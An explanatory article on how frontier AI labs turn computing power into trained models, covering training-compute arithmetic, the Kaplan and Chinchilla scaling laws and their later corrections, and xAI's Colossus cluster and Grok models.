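# Brute-force scaling and the compute race among frontier AI labs

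## How computing power is turned into a trained model

Brute-force scaling means making an AI model more capable mainly by using more computing power (compute) and data, rather than by finding new methods. Since about 2020 it has been the shared strategy of the frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable in the world. These labs are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Each lab trains its next model on more compute and data than the last, expects it to have greater general ability, and then sells it as labour.

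OpenAI is already selling its trained models. *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model it released in September 2026, is largely a list of office tasks: filling in online forms, updating customer records, and preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Software developers pay $10 for every million tokens the model reads and $50 for every million it writes. A token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than a word.

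### What a GPU does

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with text. The recipe is almost entirely multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, called matrices. Most entries in the result do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on them at the same time. Engineers first designed one such chip, the GPU (graphics processing unit), to draw video games. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes the versions in AI data centers as cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to a block of fast memory. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job.

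A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one multiplication or addition. The computation in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. That speed depends on the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026). Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that produces many of the public estimates of AI compute.

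The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database (December 2026) gives the H100's peak speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and half that, about 9.9 × 10^14, with 16-bit numbers. To compare sites that use different chips, Epoch AI divides each site's total peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100, which gives a figure in H100-equivalents (H100e). The GB200 version of Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, reaches about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 2.5 H100e. The unit measures peak speed, and real training falls well short of that.

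### One step of training, and what it costs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text or other data. A developer runs enormous quantities of text through it and adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually comes next becomes more probable. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, divides every adjustment into three steps:

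1. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model and produces predictions.
2. The backward pass works back from the errors and finds, for each parameter, how a small change would have affected them. These values are the gradients.
3. The optimisation step uses the gradients to shift every parameter slightly.

Then the next batch goes in, typically several million tokens of it, and the cycle repeats for weeks.

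The cost of this is surprisingly easy to estimate. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass needs about 2 FLOP per parameter, the approximation that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass in most layers of a network trained on large batches. That adds another 4 FLOP, and the optimisation step is negligible by comparison. Hence the rule:

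**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

(In some models only a fraction of the parameters takes part in processing any given token. For those, only that fraction counts.)

In *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated the computation needed to train Meta's LLaMA 3-70B. Meta trained the model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A single Google TPU v5p chip running continuously at its peak of 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need 435 years.

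### Why the chips need a network

Training a large model takes many chips partly because of memory. The chips have to store the parameters, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which together take up about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* puts the total for a model of 405 billion parameters at 6,480 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model in a trainable state takes 81 of them before any text is processed.

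Memory requirements explain why developers need dozens or hundreds of chips, but they use tens of thousands so that training finishes in months rather than years. *How To Scale Your Model* shows that 225 TPUs would have enough memory to train LLaMA but would take 1,752 days, close to five years. A full installation of 8,960 of the same chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would finish in 44 days.

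The simplest way to divide the work is to give each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The copies must stay identical, so after every step the chips combine their gradients across the network, as Narayanan explains in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters*. With batches of 4 million tokens, LLaMA took almost 4 million steps to train over 44 days, or about 3.8 million seconds. So nearly nine thousand chips had to synchronize a new set of parameters about once a second for six weeks, which no number of unconnected GPUs could do.

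This communication slows training because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. *Efficient Hardware Scaling and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Training of Language Models* presents tests on up to 2,048 H100s in which each added chip contributed less as the cluster grew. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, warns that chips always fall short of their advertised speeds in practice, especially when many work together.

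Engineers capture the loss in one number, utilisation: the useful arithmetic that a run performs per second, divided by the peak speed of its chips. "Useful" matters here. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, and the standard measure gives no credit for the repeated work. With utilisation included, the output of a cluster is:

**compute delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

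To make a training run larger, a lab must buy more chips, buy faster ones, keep its chips busy more of the time, or train for longer.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, which is different from being good at a job. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks such as mathematics problems or programming assignments, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Before each adjustment, the model has to write out its attempts, often many for one problem and each perhaps thousands of tokens long, and programs or other models have to grade them. Both steps use compute that pretraining doesn't need. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule, applied to the pretraining text, leaves out reinforcement learning, so a full count has to add it separately.

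Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do tasks. It needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. LLaMA 3-70B therefore needs 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per million tokens, which an H100 running at its 16-bit peak could perform in under two and a half minutes. Inference is slower in practice because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. This makes peak FLOP a poor guide to how much work a fleet of chips can deliver. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

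Each token takes 6 FLOP per parameter in training and 2 in inference, so inference has used as much compute as pretraining once a model has processed three times as many tokens as its training data contained. For a model with LLaMA's 15 trillion training tokens, that point is 45 trillion tokens, or 45,000 for each of a billion users. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimated that the company split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development.

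Published figures for "training compute" normally cover only a model's final training run and leave out the experiments that came before it, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5. They therefore understate the compute used to develop the model. A lab can use less compute on a new model's final run than on its predecessor's, but more on developing the new model overall.

### A worked example: 100,000 H100s for 90 days

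Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s in one cluster, about the size at which xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis began. It trains with 16-bit numbers, achieves 35% utilisation and keeps going for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

By the parameter rule, that is enough to train a one-trillion-parameter model on 45 trillion tokens. The same cluster could repeat the LLaMA 3-70B run in about two days. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that convinced many researchers of the value of scale in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. This cluster would finish that run in about two and a half hours.

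The total of 2.7 × 10^26 depends on the inputs chosen. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed, which also doubles the total if utilisation stays the same, though it may not. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, so the total is a cautious estimate for a cluster of this size today. A nine-day stoppage would reduce it by a tenth.

At the 2022 price the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. Two measures of their electricity use are easily confused. IT power is what the AI chips draw together with the ordinary processors, memory and network gear around them. Total facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts the draw of a single AI chip at full load at around 1,000 watts (an H100 needs somewhat less). Where it has no better data, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' draw by 1.74 to estimate IT power, then multiplies the result by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate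 the facility's peak, according to its *Methodology*. A cluster of 100,000 one-kilowatt chips thus has an IT power of 174 megawatts and needs a supply of 209 to 244 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would serve around a million American homes, so this cluster uses as much electricity as a fair-sized city.

### How fast training runs have grown

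The compute used to train notable AI models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which drew on Epoch AI's database in December 2026. At that rate, it doubles in less than six months. The data cover 1,102 models that count as notable because, for example, they set a new record or were widely used.

All the hardware terms in the formula for delivered compute have contributed to its growth. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI breakdown that attributes about 40% of the growth to more chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, which together raised the systems' computing power about 2.5-fold a year.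 Bigger machines alone therefore cannot account for the growth in training compute. Labs have also used them for longer on each model.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate in the database, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three and a half times the worked example and about 3,000 times GPT-3. OpenAI called the run its largest and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive saying the chips were Blackwells. A GB200 chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would reach the estimate in about four months, or two months with 8-bit numbers, and either is a believable length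 for a training run.

It remains an outsider's estimate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declined to discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When developers don't disclose a total, Epoch AI estimates it from what is known about the hardware and training time, from the cost, or from benchmark scores, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Epoch has no figure for about half of the notable models, and many of the missing models are among the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic may be absent because its training runs were smaller, or because nobody outside the company has been able to estimate their size.

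## GPT-3, Chinchilla and the scaling laws

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* compared the largest training runs since 2012, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. It found that their compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It would have grown sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, the rate of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips.

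According to a forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Average growth since 2010 has been slower than that trend but still far faster than Moore's law.

Rich Sutton, a researcher at the University of Alberta and DeepMind, made the best-known argument for relying on this growth. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Within a single project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people already know about the problem. But over a slightly longer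 period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the handcrafted ones. The main examples of such methods are search and learning, as Nielsen notes in a commentary on the essay.

Sutton's claim is narrower than the strategy the labs adopted. He argued about which kinds of method win in the long run and did not estimate what a lab would gain by running the same method at ten times the size. His argument also depends on computation getting cheaper, whereas most of the growth in training compute came from spending on more chips and longer runs.

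### Kaplan's power laws

OpenAI published the missing estimate in January 2020. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many small models and looked for a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute.

Their measure of error was the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable.

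The team varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They also varied the models' depth and width, the length of text a model could take in, and the number of tokens in each batch. The training text came from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

The results fell on remarkably straight lines when plotted on logarithmic axes, which is the mark of a power law. For compute, provided the lab picks the best model size for its budget and has enough data, the relation was:

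**loss ∝ 1 / compute^0.050**

The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Loss also fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The exponents are small, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The design of the model hardly seemed to matter. The researchers could change the ratio of width to depth 40-fold with little effect, and a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one. That gap is still meaningful, since by their own scaling law it takes roughly a doubling of compute to reduce loss by 3%. But the result was good news for anyone planning a large model, because they could make progress without a better design.

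Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimate, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

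In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the researchers acknowledged that they had no theory of why the laws held. They also acknowledged that their equations contradicted each other at large scale. Because training data grew so slowly relative to compute, the law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, used more than a third of that much compute.

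### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 60% of the training text, and the rest came from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. The researchers drew more often on the sources they thought better, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text. The loss followed the power law found by Kaplan and colleagues for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

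The results on actual tasks mattered more. Until then, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each job by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead used few-shot learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts the examples, typically 10 to 100, in the text given to the model before it answers. This made a different kind of business possible, in which a company trains one model and sells it for many jobs without retraining it for each.

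Few-shot ability rose with scale, and often steeply:

- **Arithmetic.** The model with 13 billion parameters managed two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and every other kind of sum less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition, 80% on three-digit addition and about 25% on four-digit addition.
- **Trivia.** On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples and 71% with them. The second figure beat a fine-tuned system that could look up documents.
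- **Last words.** LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the final word of a passage. Other researchers had seen a doubling of model size add only 1.5 points, and argued that much more hardware and data was the wrong path. GPT-3 scored 86%, against a previous record of 68%.
- **News articles.** People picked out short articles written by the smallest model 76% of the time. For GPT-3 the figure was 52%, close to guessing.

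Some of the LAMBADA gain came from the examples, which showed the model that it should answer with a single word. The same examples lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so the ability to benefit from them came with size. Scores on other tasks did not improve at all. GPT-3 scored 49% on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where random guessing would get 50%, and none of the eight models could identify a word spelled backwards.

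*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the summary of a workshop on GPT-3, records that several participants expected the gains from scaling to continue in much larger models. One compared the work to large particle accelerator experiments. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), from Anthropic, says that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in larger models. Investors could be fairly confident that the next model would be better in general, even though they could not know exactly what it would do.

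### A smaller model with more data

Other companies followed the recipe closely, including the part that turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, listed the largest models of the day. Nearly all had seen about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Dividing tokens by parameters shows how little text each model had for its size:

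| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

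The DeepMind team suspected that these models were too large for their training. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
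2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Small models had too few parameters and large ones saw too little text, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave 0.46.

All three results are far below Kaplan's 0.73. They imply that a lab should enlarge its model and its data in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, it should train a model about three times as large on about three times as much text.

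The formula has become the standard way of writing a scaling law. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is:

**L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the penalty for training on a limited number of tokens. Enlarging the model does not reduce the last term, so training a huge model on 300 billion tokens wastes compute.

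To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, it scored 65.1% against 54.4%. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run.

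The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored its parameters at higher precision during training. In tests on smaller models, those changes alone lowered the loss. DeepMind did only one such pair of large runs because of the cost. Still, it had predicted the result from the 400 small runs before training Chinchilla.

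### Where the first advice went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers normally lower the rate toward the end of a run, which improves the model. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all lengths of training and estimated the results of short runs from the loss partway through long ones, when the rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it is and distorted the trade-off between model size and data.

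Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later found better explanations in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and needed three corrections to make it agree with Hoffmann's: counting the computation in the model's last layer, changing the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and tuning the optimiser separately at each scale. Careful lowering of the learning rate was not essential.

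Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The omission makes little difference in a large model, but one of their smallest models, with two layers, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table. The table's share of the total shrinks as models grow, so a count that leaves it out rises proportionally faster than the true size. A scaling law fitted to small models using this count therefore overstates how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Several companies had then used that fit to plan models thousands of times larger.

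Hoffmann's paper contained an error of its own. Its formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods pointed to 20 and the team had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, from Epoch AI, investigated without access to the original data. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

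**L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658**

This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other results. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The team had also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13%. The stated margins of error were also far too small, and justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

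Chinchilla's practical advice still holds, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it remains sound when researchers deliberately alter the inputs. The individual constants are less certain: Besiroglu and colleagues estimated one of them at 2,085, with a standard error of almost 1,300.

As a rule of thumb, a lab that wants the lowest loss for its training budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter. For a training run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP on the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the previous section, that means 1.5 trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The supply of good text may separately limit much larger runs. Meta trained LLaMA 3-70B on more than 200 tokens per parameter, over ten times the recommended ratio. The rule ignores the cost of inference. For a given loss, a smaller model trained on more tokens costs more to train but less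 to run, so this approach is sensible if the model will have many users.

### What ten times the compute buys

The formula lets a lab estimate the return on a larger budget. When it divides the compute in the best way, the penalty for limited size and the penalty for limited training shrink at the same rate:

**reducible loss ∝ 1 / compute^(αβ / (α + β))**

With Hoffmann's values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^−0.154 is 0.70. With the corrected values, the exponent is 0.178 and the cut is 34%.

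By the time a model reaches Chinchilla's size, most of its loss is irreducible. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible part to 0.104, which cuts the total by just 2.7%, to 1.921. The probability the model typically assigns to the actual next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They argued that if part of the loss is noise that no model can remove, the loss above that floor is the more meaningful measure, and even a small decrease in it might greatly improve quality. Most tokens are either easy to predict or a matter of taste. The remaining gains may lie in the few that depend on getting a calculation or a chain of reasoning right, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from a loss curve.

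### From lower loss to useful work

Customers don't pay for better next-token prediction in itself, so the business case for scaling also depends on lower loss bringing new abilities that they will pay for.

Models generally become more capable as their loss falls, but unevenly. Between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3, loss fell smoothly, while answers to three-digit addition problems went from rarely correct to 80% correct. The loss curve did not show where that jump would occur. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

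Later attempts to forecast particular abilities have had mixed success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers on offer, as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability and still score no better if the probability it gives to one of the wrong answers rises faster.

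Loss can still be a useful guide to a model's abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their size and design differ. But a lab that changes its training data between generations can no longer compare their losses so directly. The scaling laws also describe only pretraining, and reinforcement learning has its own scaling behaviour.

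The scaling formulas do not predict how a model's ability will translate into revenue. A model that completes a task correctly 60% of the time may be worth very little to a firm that has to check every answer, while one that is correct 99% of the time may be worth a great deal. Whether the next tenfold increase in compute will make a model reliable enough for any given task is uncertain, so paying for it is a commercial bet.

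### Predicting GPT-4

A very large training run is too expensive to repeat, so engineers need to know in advance that their settings will work. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models built in the same way, none of which had used more than one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss to the small models' results. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any of its results, the team predicted the loss GPT-4 would reach on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

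The team also tried to predict something closer to useful work, the share of programming problems in a test called HumanEval that GPT-4 would solve. They used models with up to one thousandth of its compute, set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The forecasts were good on most levels, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. Some abilities are therefore predictable, but the method needs problems that small models can solve at least occasionally. It cannot predict abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones an investor would most like to know about.

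The exam results were just as uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. Its English literature result did not improve, and its score on one school mathematics competition fell from 36 to 30.

The GPT-3 paper listed the model's size, data and training settings, but OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. By then, the general plan could no longer be kept secret. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown had left to co-found Anthropic in 2021 with Dario Amodei, who had guided the scaling-law research at OpenAI. In 2023, Google's researchers measured the balance between parameters and data again and confirmed that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reached a similar result in 2024. DeepSeek added that with better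 data a lab should use fewer tokens per parameter.

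## Colossus 1 and the Grok models trained on it

By 2023, a newcomer with enough money could copy the scaling approach. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman. In July 2023 he founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. The company calls its language models Grok and at first offered them only to paying users of X, Musk's social network.

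xAI trained Grok 2, which came out in August 2024, on about 15,000 H100s, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. Some chatbot leaderboards already placed that model among the most capable. For Grok 3, Musk wanted nearly seven times as many chips in a single cluster, which was more than any competitor had. xAI had raised $6 billion from investors that May, and 100,000 H100s at $34,000 each would use up more than half of it.

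### A data center in 122 days

xAI put the cluster, Colossus, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where Electrolux had made household appliances. It brought 100,000 H100s online over the first weekend of September 2024. Musk said the job had taken 122 days from start to finish. That counts back to early May, although Hetzner dates the choice of the site to June. By Nvidia's account, only 19 days passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour of the building sponsored by the server maker Supermicro, thought the speed of construction as notable as the size.

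xAI saved construction time by using an existing factory. It also took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, as Hetzner reported, at a time when every large developer was short of them.

Electricity was harder to find. In July 2024 the site had 8 megawatts, and the local substation could supply at most 50. Memphis's utility expected Colossus to draw up to 150 megawatts and use a million gallons of cooling water a day. The power estimate was realistic, since an H100 draws about 700 watts and 100,000 of them would need 146 to 171 megawatts under Epoch AI's multipliers for surrounding equipment and cooling. xAI made up the shortfall with portable gas turbines. In December 2024, while the utility was still working to meet xAI's first request for power, the company announced that the site would grow to a million GPUs (Fortune, 2025).

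### Network, cooling and batteries

The first 100,000 GPUs sit in four halls of 25,000, with eight GPUs to a server. GPUs in the same server exchange data over fast direct links, but data moving between servers has to cross a network. Many builders of large training clusters used InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers. xAI instead chose Spectrum-X, Nvidia's adaptation for AI of Ethernet, the standard that connects ordinary offices and data centers. Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection.

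Ordinary Ethernet is poorly suited to training because thousands of large transfers start at almost the same moment when the copies of a model combine their gradients. Several transfers end up sharing a cable, and the whole cluster has to wait for the slowest one. Spectrum-X spreads the traffic over many paths and slows the senders down before a cable becomes congested. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a post by the data center services company Introl, reports that Colossus reached 95% of the network's theoretical throughput with Spectrum-X, compared with 60% on traditional Ethernet.

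Combining gradients across the network lengthens each training step by roughly 14% at 95% throughput and 22% at 60%. This estimate assumes that each copy of a one-trillion-parameter model occupies 256 chips, so the cluster holds about 390 copies. Each chip then has gradients for 3.9 billion parameters, or 7.8 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers, and the usual way of combining them sends that amount across the network about twice. This takes 0.33 seconds at 95% throughput and 0.52 seconds at 60%, while the arithmetic for a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 2.4 seconds if the chips run at 40% of their peak. Engineers can avoid part of this delay by starting to send some gradients while the chips are still calculating others.

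Cooling limited how tightly xAI could pack the chips. Each rack holds eight servers, or 64 GPUs, and the GPUs alone give off 45 kilowatts of heat, as much as 30 electric space heaters, in a volume the size of a wardrobe. That much heat is hard to remove with fans, and spreading the servers out would require a larger building and longer cables. xAI instead pipes liquid through metal plates on the chips. A pump at the bottom of each rack circulates the liquid, and a heat exchanger in the rear door absorbs heat from the parts that fans still cool. The building, a former appliance factory, had none of this plumbing, so xAI had to install it for more than 1,500 racks.

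xAI installed Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, to smooth out rapid swings in power demand that most factories don't have. During a training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange gradients. If each of 100,000 chips dropped from 700 watts to 350 during the pause, the site's demand would fall by 35 megawatts and jump back a moment later, every few seconds, for months. Generators can't follow changes that fast, and swings of this size can disturb the supply to other customers. The batteries charge when demand drops and discharge when it returns.

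### Doubling the site

By February 2025, Colossus had 200,000 GPUs. The second 100,000 took 92 days to install, according to Introl. Pilz and colleagues estimate that about half of the new chips were H200s, a later version of the H100. The H200 has better memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, though Hetzner described it as roughly twice as powerful.

With 200,000 chips, Colossus was the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 in the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, with a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP per second. They estimated that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. The chips account for nearly all of the hardware cost, since 200,000 at $34,000 each comes to $6.8 billion. Epoch AI's multipliers give 292 to 341 megawatts, which is consistent with the power estimate.

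xAI later added 30,000 GB200s, which brought the total to about 230,000 chips by December 2025. At 2.5 H100e each, the newcomers were 13% of the chips and supplied 27% of the peak speed.

But mixing chip generations makes training harder. The copies of a model have to finish each step together, so a fast chip waits for a slow one unless engineers give it a larger share of the work. The GB200 also comes in racks of 72 directly linked chips instead of servers of eight, so engineers have to divide up the model differently. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, cited the mix as one reason Musk stopped using Colossus 1 to train Grok and leased it to Anthropic for inference. Training moved to Colossus 2, a newer site with Blackwell chips.

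### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Musk had hoped to release Grok 3 by December 2024 and had said it should then be the most powerful AI in the world. It came out in February 2025. It was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. xAI pretrained it on 100,000 H100s. If that took three months at 40% utilisation, the total was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-3.

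An early version went straight to first place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. This was 19 months after xAI was founded. The rankings mostly reflect which answers people like in a short exchange, however, and a lab didn't need this much compute to make a good model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, perhaps a tenth as much. Coding was Anthropic's strength, and a year later Musk conceded that Grok was behind in it.

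xAI said it gave Grok 4, released in July 2025, the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 but ten times the compute for reinforcement learning, a figure Palazzolo highlights in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning and reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*.

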